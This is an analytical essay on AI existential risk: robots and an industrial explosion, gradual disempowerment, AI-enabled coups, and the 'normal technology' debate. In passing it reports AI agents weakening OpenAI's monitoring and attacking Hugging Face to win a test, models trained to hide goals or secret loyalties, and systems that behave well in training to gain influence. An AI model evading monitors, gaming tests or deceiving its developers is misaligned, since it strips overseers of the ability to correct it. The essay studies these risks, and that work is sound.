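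The other objection was that people would not want so many goods. One reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Governments might want the output for an arms race, and Binder expects companies and countries to reinvest to keep up with rivals. But his calculation shows how fast industry could grow, and industry's owners might choose a slower pace.

Binder also considers what would happen if machines could do 19 of every 20 tasks. People freed from those tasks could do the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before workers ran out. Lee's example of the Chilean mine makes this less convincing, since the available workers might live in the wrong places or lack the right skills.

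### Would AGI bring capable robots with it?

All of Binder's results assume that AGI can do physical work. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks that have no sense of touch. Binder concludes that robots need more intelligence, rather than better hardware, to do physical work.

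Operating a robot by remote control is a remote job, so AGI could do it almost by definition. But the robot's hands and sensors would still limit which physical jobs it could do, however skilled the operator.

Rodney Brooks, who has designed robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots lack touch. He notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. In one experiment he describes, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

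Companies such as Tesla and Figure planned to teach robots by showing them videos of people working. Brooks objects that video does not record touch. AI learned to process speech and images partly because engineers had already spent decades working out how to record and transmit them, but they have no comparable technology for touch. In September 2025 he wrote that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier, according to Scientific American, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called it "a few-years-away problem". Both men have a financial interest, since Huang's company sells chips for robots and Brooks's company makes wheeled robots that compete with humanoids.

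The match experiment also offers some support for Binder, because the woman eventually lit the match, though she still had feeling in the rest of her hand. A robot that took four times as long as a person could do the same amount of work each week by running for 168 hours instead of 40. Factories could also replace tasks that need sensitive fingers with ones that don't, for example by attaching tools directly to robot arms.

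Brooks and Binder could both be right, because Brooks criticises current training methods while Binder assumes an AI that can do the work of human engineers. Such an AI could help invent better touch sensors, but it would still have to build and test them, so robots that can do most physical work could arrive several years after AGI.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing very fast, although estimates vary. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three counts for the first half of 2026: 19,100 worldwide, more than 22,000 worldwide, and more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a count of nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC, more than five times as many as a year earlier. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao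 and Zhang, 2026) cites the highest figure, more than 40,000 from China, which comes from a Chinese industry report.

If manufacturers make 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and double their production every year, they will have made 100 million, the lower end of Lee's range, after about 11 years. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even unimpressive ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. By that measure, the evidence for Cotra's view has become stronger.

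The robots' usefulness has not grown nearly as quickly. About 60% of humanoids are used for data collection, research or entertainment, according to Economist figures cited in Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026). Li (2026) argues in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that companies have shown they can build humanoids in large numbers, but now have to show that the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify building so many.

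Factory results show that humanoid robots are still unreliable. In March 2026, two Xiaomi robots fitted nuts on a car assembly line for three hours and succeeded 90.2% of the time, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*. At one attempt every 76 seconds, they failed about once every 13 minutes. eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone* reports that just over 80% of Figure's newly built robots pass their final inspection.

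Battery life and durability are also problems. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* says that most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge. Life.ru reports that one company, Reflex Robotics, is trying to make joints that last for 20 million bends. A joint that bent every two seconds, day and night, would reach that limit in about 15 months. On Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself well before then, in six weeks. But the 20 million bends are a target, and the six-week estimate assumes that the robot can replace a worker, which it could not do if it failed every few minutes.

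*China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), a Reuters report, supports Cotra's view that robots' brains are worse than their bodies. Executives and researchers told Reuters that Chinese companies make excellent hardware, but the robots struggle whenever they have to depart from a routine. One executive said that much of what people see the robots do is a performance made to look like work.

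The same report contains evidence for Lee's side. At a training centre in southern China, people wearing headsets control humanoid robots to produce examples for AI to learn from. An experienced trainer gets one usable movement in about 50 attempts, and a novice gets one in 300. Humans are already controlling these robots, so poor intelligence cannot be the whole problem. The cause may be the robots' hands, their lack of touch or the clumsy controls, and an AI connected directly to the robot would avoid only the last of these.

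As of late 2026, robots could not come close to running the supply chain that AI depends on. But their numbers were growing rapidly, which suggests that robot hardware would be available if someone solved the problems of control and reliability. AGI might help with both.

### What people would lose

Human workers could stop AI by going on strike, but a strike would have no effect once machines did their jobs. People could still try to shut the system down, but if it resisted, they might have to capture or destroy its power stations and factories.

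Waiting would make this harder. An automated economy that doubled every year would be four times as large after two years, and it could build weapons as well as robots. In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, automated industry lowers Q, the chance that humanity recovers after a catastrophe, even if it doesn't make the catastrophe more likely.

Rulers have also depended on human cooperation to stay in power. They have always needed soldiers to fight and citizens to pay taxes, and Binder argues that this need has helped keep governments accountable. Soldiers can, for example, refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with robot soldiers and automated factories would not need human soldiers or its citizens' taxes. Binder compares such a government to a state that lives on oil money and can ignore its people.

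Oil wealth does not always weaken democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive when a government has income that doesn't come from taxes. But Norway still needs people to run its economy and serve in its army. No country has shown that its institutions would last if the government needed its citizens for neither.

An AI that took control would gain the same independence, and it would no longer endanger itself by killing people.

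### Are robots enough by themselves?

Gil suggests that robotics alone could threaten the species. Binder's calculation supports part of this claim, because his industrial explosion doesn't require self-improving AI or self-spreading software. It does require AGI, because without AGI the robots would be like today's industrial arms, which are strong and precise but rely on people to tell them what to do.

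Even AGI and robots together would not make catastrophe inevitable. Machines could be self-sufficient and still obey people, and a country could automate every factory while keeping the power to stop them all. As Binder points out, the same machines could build houses and hospitals. If the machines did obey, the danger would come from the people in command, who might use them to seize power.

This arrangement is safe only while the machines continue to obey. The AI agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 were running on computers that the company could switch off. A similar failure would be much more serious in a system that controlled millions of robots and its own electricity supply.

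Robots therefore remove a safeguard, but the threat itself has to come from something else, such as misalignment or human ambition. One response would be to keep the safeguard by reserving some essential jobs in power stations and chip factories for people. Binder's arithmetic suggests that the economic cost might be low. If people kept one task in 20, production could still grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. The policy would protect people only if robots could not quickly learn the reserved jobs, and every company or country that adopted it would be tempted to automate those jobs before its rivals did.

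## Can the risk become existential without either step?

People could lose control of their future even if AI systems never rebel. They might hand over so many decisions to AI that they could not take them back, or a small group might use obedient AI to seize power from everyone else. Neither process has to begin with an AI redesigning itself or controlling robots.

### Why institutions serve people

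*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, culture and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but much of their influence comes from being needed. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

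In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. A café has a reason to sell coffee that its customers like because they have money to spend, and they have money because other businesses need their work. If AI did that work, the money would go to whoever controlled the AI, and businesses would have less reason to make what everyone else wanted.

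People would not necessarily become poorer. If the economy grew 20-fold, workers would earn twice as much in total even if labour's share of it fell from 60% to 6%. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

Culture also depends on people, because ideas have always needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined its believers' community tended to disappear with it. AI can now write, choose and pass on ideas itself, which weakens this limit. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in later models' training data. Some models from other companies would then imitate Sydney after a few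 lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the personality had spread partly because AI could reproduce it so easily.

Governments need people for more than the taxes and soldiers that Binder discusses. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education while they were autocracies because their economies needed skilled workers, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped both become democracies two generations later. Officials and judges can also use discretion when applying a rule would be cruel. If AI drafted and applied the law, that discretion might disappear, and citizens might need AI just to understand their obligations.

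Competition could push institutions to replace people even if nobody wanted the overall result and no AI sought power. A company can copy an AI worker, run it day and night, and avoid the minimum wages and social security payments required for human staff. Students may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers with fewer skilled people to hire.

### How the losses could reinforce one another

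The connections that let one institution correct another, as when governments regulate companies, can also spread harm. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes. A company that had replaced its workers with AI could likewise use the profits to lobby for weaker rules on AI, and the weaker rules would bring it more profit.

Even a sensible remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy what they want, but they depend on the government for money and it no longer depends on them for taxes. A government that regulates AI propaganda gains power over what its citizens may say. If voters get more direct control to prevent abuse of that power, propaganda aimed at them becomes more effective.

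This explains why fixing one institution at a time might fail, but it does not show that every fix must fail. Pensioners depend on the state for money and still have plenty of political power. But their governments need other people's taxes and labour, so pensioners are only a partial guide to a country where hardly anyone works.

### Christiano's slow and sudden failures

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had made a similar argument in *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes a slow failure and a sudden one.

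The slow failure comes from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. An AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to check. It is much harder to train an AI to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. As AI gets better at reaching measurable targets, institutions could meet their targets while failing at their real purpose. For example, a police force could reduce complaints by suppressing them. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a small example, since the agents that carried it out were trying to get a good test result by any means available.

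The sudden failure requires some AI systems to seek influence. Such systems might behave well in training because doing so is a good way to gain influence, so developers who selected the best-behaved systems could end up with those best at pretending. The systems would remain useful until people depended on them too heavily to recover if many failed together. A war or natural disaster could then set off a chain of failures, or automated forces might ignore their generals' orders. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that alarms them enough to act.

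The sudden failure is harder to establish because it requires AI to have a motive, and the incidents of 2026 provided little evidence of AI seeking power over people. The most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a general collapse. The slow failure avoids both difficulties. Christiano thinks rapid AI progress would make both failures worse, but he is worried even if people have several years to respond.

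### Decisive and accumulative risk

Slow damage can also end in a sudden collapse without any AI seeking influence. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a *decisive* risk, in which an abrupt event causes extinction or permanent decline, from an *accumulative* one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The two have different causes and spread differently:

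| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each doing local damage |
| How the harm spreads | Through nearly every part of society | Through particular groups of connected institutions |
| How it becomes catastrophic | It escalates rapidly, with nothing to slow it | Harms build up and interact until society can no longer absorb a shock |

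Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have destroyed public trust, and household devices have become easy targets for hackers. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with crises at home to respond together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

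These connections can make it much more likely that all the systems fail in the same crisis. Suppose five essential systems each have a 10% chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures were independent, all five would fail in one crisis out of 100,000. But if the systems form a chain, in which each failure raises the next system's chance of failing to 50%, the probability that all five fail is 0.1 × 0.5^4, or about 0.6%, which is 625 times as high.

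Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is much more interconnected, and cites how quickly disruption spread during the COVID-19 pandemic. Interconnection explains why a collapse could reach every country, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and the world recovered from the pandemic. Her accumulative scenario therefore supports the possibility of a global catastrophe better than that of an irreversible collapse.

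Gradual disempowerment does not have this problem in the same form, because nothing has to collapse. The institutions could keep working well, which might make people less likely to demand control back.

### Could people notice and reverse a slow loss?

A slow loss gives people more time to resist than a sudden attack. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. In these accounts, people let their society slide towards disaster without serious opposition, which would be historically unusual. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded protection from AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier protesters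 did.

Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in the European Union, China and the United States, because their laws and political systems differ. This is an important objection because disempowerment is existential only if it happens everywhere. A large region that stayed under human control could help others recover.

Opposition does not always succeed, however. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and suggests that people whose livelihoods depended on AI might form a powerful group to defend it. Christiano expects countries that restrict AI to fall behind economically and militarily. If two economies of equal size grew by 3% and 10% a year, the faster-growing one would be about seven times as large as the other after 30 years. The slower country might still govern itself, but it would have much less influence over everyone else's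 future.

The warning signs could also be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future in which wages rise while people do the remaining tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone who relied on wages as a warning would see them rise until quite late. Better measures might include the share of major business decisions that AI makes and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

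Governments could require human approval for important decisions or limit what AI systems may own. But the more profit such a rule cost companies, the more reason they would have to evade it. Kulveit and colleagues regard these measures mostly as stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

Jedlička is probably right that people would resist. Resistance makes a smooth, uniform decline unlikely, but people could still lose. The machine-breakers' employers still needed human workers after installing the machines, but future employers might not.

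### Would owners and voters keep control?

People would still have legal rights while all this happened. Shareholders would own the AI companies, and citizens could elect governments to regulate them. Kulveit and colleagues question how much ownership would protect people, citing England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But those entrepreneurs were also people, so the example shows that one group of owners can lose power to another without showing that humanity as a whole can lose it.

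Christiano gives a stronger reason for doubt. Investors may own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while AI advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. Politicians could be misled in the same way if they relied on AI to recommend a law, write it and explain it.

Legal control is useful only if people can tell when a system is disobeying them and can make it stop. Using one AI to check another would help if people had at least one system they could trust. Aligning individual systems therefore matters here too, although Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would not be enough. Every AI could follow its owner's instructions while competition between the owners steadily reduced everyone else's influence.

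### The dispute over delegation

Some people may willingly hand over authority to AI. Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (25 November 2026) described a debate over whether humans should willingly step aside for AI. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), the report said some people at Anthropic believed sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decision-making.

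Two of Anthropic's competitors, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, objected to the idea, warning against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

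However, Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei thought giving AI more freedom would save many lives and was clearly desirable for many particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish.

The dispute shows that delegation is a real choice that people at leading AI companies are already debating. It does not show that anyone plans to put AI in charge of a country. All three executives publicly opposed that, which supports Jedlička's view that people will resist. But their companies compete to sell systems that take over more and more work, so their public statements are only weak evidence of what they will do.

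Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is reasonable, but it may not prevent gradual disempowerment. Drafting a budget, assessing a benefit claim and choosing a military target are also tasks, and a government could delegate each one separately without ever deciding to hand over power. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the process into a transfer of authority to AI, an erosion of people's ability to act for themselves, and the loss of any realistic way to regain it. The November dispute is evidence about the transfer, but it doesn't show whether the transfer would become irreversible. People who kept the skills and institutions needed to replace the AI could still change their minds.

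### How a small group could use AI to seize power

A group of people could also take control deliberately. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how company executives, heads of state or military officers might do this with AI that surpassed the best human experts in areas such as strategy, persuasion and hacking. AI could reduce their dependence on human soldiers, officials and workers in three ways:

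- A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obeyed only the leader. This might happen openly, especially during a war, if a head of state insisted that military AI follow his orders.
- An AI company's chief executive could secretly make a model loyal to himself. That model could pass the loyalty to its successors as it helped to build them, until a government bought one for its armed forces.
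- A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves, so that nobody else could match their planning or their hacking.

Researchers have already trained models to hide their true goals, but in April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. It expected this to become easier once AI did most of the work of building AI.

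Several of Forethought's scenarios rely on robot soldiers that obey a person, and others need only human soldiers. In one example, most of an army's staff use the same AI adviser. A group of officers hacks it and makes every copy report that a coup has already succeeded with broad support. Coups often work by convincing potential opponents that resistance is hopeless, so the false report could help the coup succeed. In another example, a president takes control of all the country's leading AI projects and uses them to win elections and prosecute opponents. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign country and claims emergency powers.

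An AI-enabled coup would build on older methods of seizing power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, sometimes with only a few battalions. But coups are rare in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the country's institutions and expect other soldiers to be. An AI-enabled coup there would have to overcome that loyalty or make it irrelevant.

Self-improving AI would make this easier by giving one company or government a large lead. Chan and colleagues warn that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else, though they add that spreading AI to more people could help preserve those checks. A government might also gain a lead without an intelligence explosion by merging all its country's AI projects, and Forethought thinks such a lead could last for many years.

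Forethought believes that precautions could make the danger very small. Armed forces could buy AI from several independent suppliers, and outside auditors could test models for secret loyalties. No single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. A determined leader might remove some of these protections, but many leaders would probably attempt a coup only if it were easy, so even imperfect protections could prevent some attempts.

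### What would make a dictatorship permanent?

People's misuse of technology is usually an ordinary risk. Gil places it at the tool level for that reason, and none of the coups between 1950 and 2010 ended humanity's hopes of recovery. But the recovery test depends on what people could do afterwards, not on whether a human or an AI caused the harm. A coup would become existential if AI removed all the usual ways dictatorships end.

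Forethought suggests how AI might do so. Some of these methods would need machines that can do physical work, but others would not:

| How dictatorships can end | How AI could prevent it | Would this need robots? |
|---|---|---|
| Allies or soldiers turn against the ruler | Loyal AI systems replace them | Not for officials, but probably for soldiers |
| Citizens strike or revolt | AI identifies opponents early and does the strikers' work | Not for surveillance, but for much of the work |
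| The ruler dies | AI systems continue to pursue the ruler's goals | No |
| Other countries defeat or outlast the regime | A lead in AI gives the regime dominance over them | Probably, if it had to occupy them |

AI without robots could help a ruler take power and hold it for longer, but the regime would still depend on people to grow food and guard prisons. Those workers might never get a chance to rebel, especially under constant surveillance. But a regime that has to prevent rebellion forever is less secure than one with nothing to fear from it. Foreign countries are another obstacle to permanent rule, because a coup in one country would leave the others free unless that country's AI gave it power over the whole world.

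A human dictatorship might not count as permanent human disempowerment, since at least one person would still have influence. While alive, the ruler could in principle restore everyone's freedom. If AI systems kept enforcing his wishes after he died, nobody alive would have any real control. Even during his lifetime, the regime might still fit Ord's category of an unrecoverable dystopia.

A human takeover could turn into an AI takeover. Forethought points out that a coup leader could unknowingly rely on misaligned AI. The coup might succeed at first, but the AI could then take power from the leader.

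### Do these routes refute the two-step argument?

Existential risk may not require runaway self-improvement or robots. Institutions can hand over authority to AI that people designed, and a small group can use such AI to seize control. Neither route depends on self-improvement, though it would make both more dangerous.

Robots are harder to leave out, because disempowerment has to be permanent to be existential. As long as the economy needs human physical labor, people have a way to regain their influence, though they may not use it. Ordinary commercial automation could remove that opportunity without any AI seizing control of the machines. Manipulation or surveillance could also remove it without robots, by permanently preventing people from acting together, but nobody has shown that this could work indefinitely.

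Gil's argument is about the survival of the species, and the physical step remains important for extinction. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that gradual disempowerment could lead to extinction if people lost access to the resources they need to live. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who personally estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. But Critch expects this to involve automated industries that can sustain an economy without people, so this route still includes the kind of physical automation that Gil describes.

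The two-step argument therefore explains extinction better than disempowerment. Gil's ban on advanced robots could still help prevent disempowerment by keeping human labour necessary and preserving people's power to strike. But it would not stop a government from letting AI write its laws, or a president from using AI to rig an election.

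## Is AI a normal technology after all?

In nearly every route to an existential outcome described so far, AI gains great power over the world or gives that power to somebody. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can prevent this without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

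In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to describe even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over several decades, and they accept that its abilities may keep increasing indefinitely. But they argue that these abilities do little until people put AI to use, which gives people many chances to shape the benefits and harms. If they are right, AI poses an ordinary technology risk, because people will be able to find its faults and correct them.

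The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecasts, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They answered some of its points in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology.

Disputes of this kind are seldom about values. *Why They Disagree* compares the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, an optimist, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

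### How quickly AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and the spread of those products into everyday use, which they call diffusion. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around production lines and reorganise the work.

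Safety concerns slow the spread of AI further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly picking up diagnoses that doctors had already made.

The AI Futures Project replies that hospitals are among the most cautious users, and that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which legal professionals' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also gives the example of Grok, a chatbot that began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owners took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it for facts.

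Narayanan and Kapoor object in their guide that such figures show little about what people use AI for. In one survey, most doctors used it, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. All these figures are now more than a year old.

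Two studies of programmers from 2026 are a better test. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This supports the AI Futures Project's view, because a determined employer got its staff to use AI heavily without an obvious loss of quality. But somebody still has to review each proposed change before it becomes part of a finished product.

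According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. This strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that faster work at one stage would run into delays at the next. Anthropic's own figures show a similar gap, since its engineers wrote eight times as much code while its models improved about twice as fast.

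However, slow diffusion through the whole economy may offer little protection against existential risk. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces, and an AI company can use a new model the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis and expect risks to come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were running in an internal test, and one of the models behind them had no customers.

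The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn from the real world. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars needed more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so the obstacle is how little AI learns from each hour of experience, which could improve. One reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles objected that beginners steer correctly without anyone explaining the counterintuitive movements, so they may be using abilities that evolved long before motorcycles. AI would not start with those abilities, though once one system had learned a skill, a company could copy it to every machine.

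Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect self-improvement to remove these limits, because an AI cannot get around a regulator or a shortage of real-world data by redesigning itself. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if researchers achieve recursive self-improvement, but in 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close. That view is harder to defend given METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Their wider argument could still hold, because diminishing returns could stop the acceleration from compounding.

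### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better knowledge and tools. AI could escape control only after its abilities had given it power. Many people who fear superintelligence expect AI to gain that power and concentrate on aligning its aims with ours. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent AI from gaining it.

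"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. It says that intelligence has no single scale and that the fair comparison is between AI and people who are using AI. The AI Futures Project responds by citing a 2017 spoof paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either, since a long, thin snake is larger than a person in one way and smaller in another, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The project adds that even without superintelligence, people would face machines that are as able as the most brilliant humans, much faster, and easy to mass-produce.

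The spoof deals well with the problem of measurement. AI could far surpass people whether or not anyone could give its intelligence a number.

Comparing AI with people who use AI raises a more serious problem. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in chess, a human working with a computer can hardly do better than accept the computer's moves. They think few other tasks are like this. If military planning became like chess, a general with an AI adviser would be very powerful but contribute little except permission. The AI's ability would count as the general's power only while the AI obeyed, and the two sides disagree about whether it would.

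### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think humans already forecast nearly as well as the randomness of events allows. The AI Futures Project replies that an observer in 1980 might have said the same of professional pundits, whom better-trained forecasters later outperformed.

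The evidence on persuasion is better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 online conversations. One group was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a control group who chatted about something else, people who talked to the debaters shifted their agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Those who talked to AI shifted by 12.9 points, about 55% more.

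The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters by showing them what the AI would have written in their place. This reduced the gap to 4.1 points. The gap between the AI and the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in 95 seconds.

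Narayanan and Kapoor had said that speed is irrelevant to most tasks. They could attribute AI's win here to faster typing rather than a better understanding of people, but then speed decided the outcome.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. This still does not test the exact prediction, because people often choose to give to charity anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed an earlier donation test for that reason. Their prediction therefore still stands, but it is much narrower than a claim that AI cannot out-persuade experts.

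*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) also supports their distinction between capability and power. In the experiment, 3,160 people received a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, this had shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly. On a vote for or against a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret arguments had an effect of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

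The main obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the secret group had encountered it. The researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to prompt such conversations, but 40% of the group never encountered the subject. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, its effect on the others was about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.6), less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks evidently had much less effect than a sustained argument.

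The AI Futures Project is therefore right that AI can beat experts in a conversation about politics, but, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, this ability gives it much less influence in ordinary life. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers.

This is more reassuring about elections than about an AI takeover. An AI trying to escape control would not need to convince the public, but it might need to convince a few engineers. It would have many chances to do so, because they already discuss its work with it all day. Neither experiment tested whether AI could persuade people like that to break their employer's rules. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages much as spam filters block junk email, but that would not help an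 engineer whose own assistant was manipulating them.

### Control without perfect alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will far surpass the people who use it, so they think people can control it without perfecting its aims. They recommend methods that engineers already use, such as monitoring, automatic circuit breakers, and giving each system access only to what it needs. They expect little from training models to refuse harmful requests, because a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is advertising something or trying to steal passwords, but an email filter can still catch the attempted theft.

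They expect companies to adopt these controls because unreliable AI is bad for business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They also expect dangerous systems to fail early. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its makers would redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

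The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, but doubts it would work against a superintelligence. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password is enough to stop everyone else, but a government facing a hostile intelligence service also has to make sure its own staff are loyal. The equivalent for AI is alignment. Using AIs as guards might not help either, because if they were misaligned too, they could make a deal with the attackers.

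The incidents of 2026 give each side some support. OpenAI's standard safeguards made its models far less likely to attack infrastructure, but the company had left them out of the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Customers can punish a company for an unsafe product, but not for how it handles a model they have never seen. Agents also weakened OpenAI's monitoring, which is itself one of the controls on AI systems.

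For today's models, this evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view. We can infer much less from it about a system that could recognise a test and behave well until it had power. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers have an advantage because they can examine a model's internal workings. That advantage will last only if the methods for examining models improve as fast as the models do.

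### Speculative risks and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war, by contrast, depends on unpredictable events that no measurement could settle today. They add that estimates of AI risk are a poor basis for policy because they are only personal judgements, with no record of similar events or precise model behind them.

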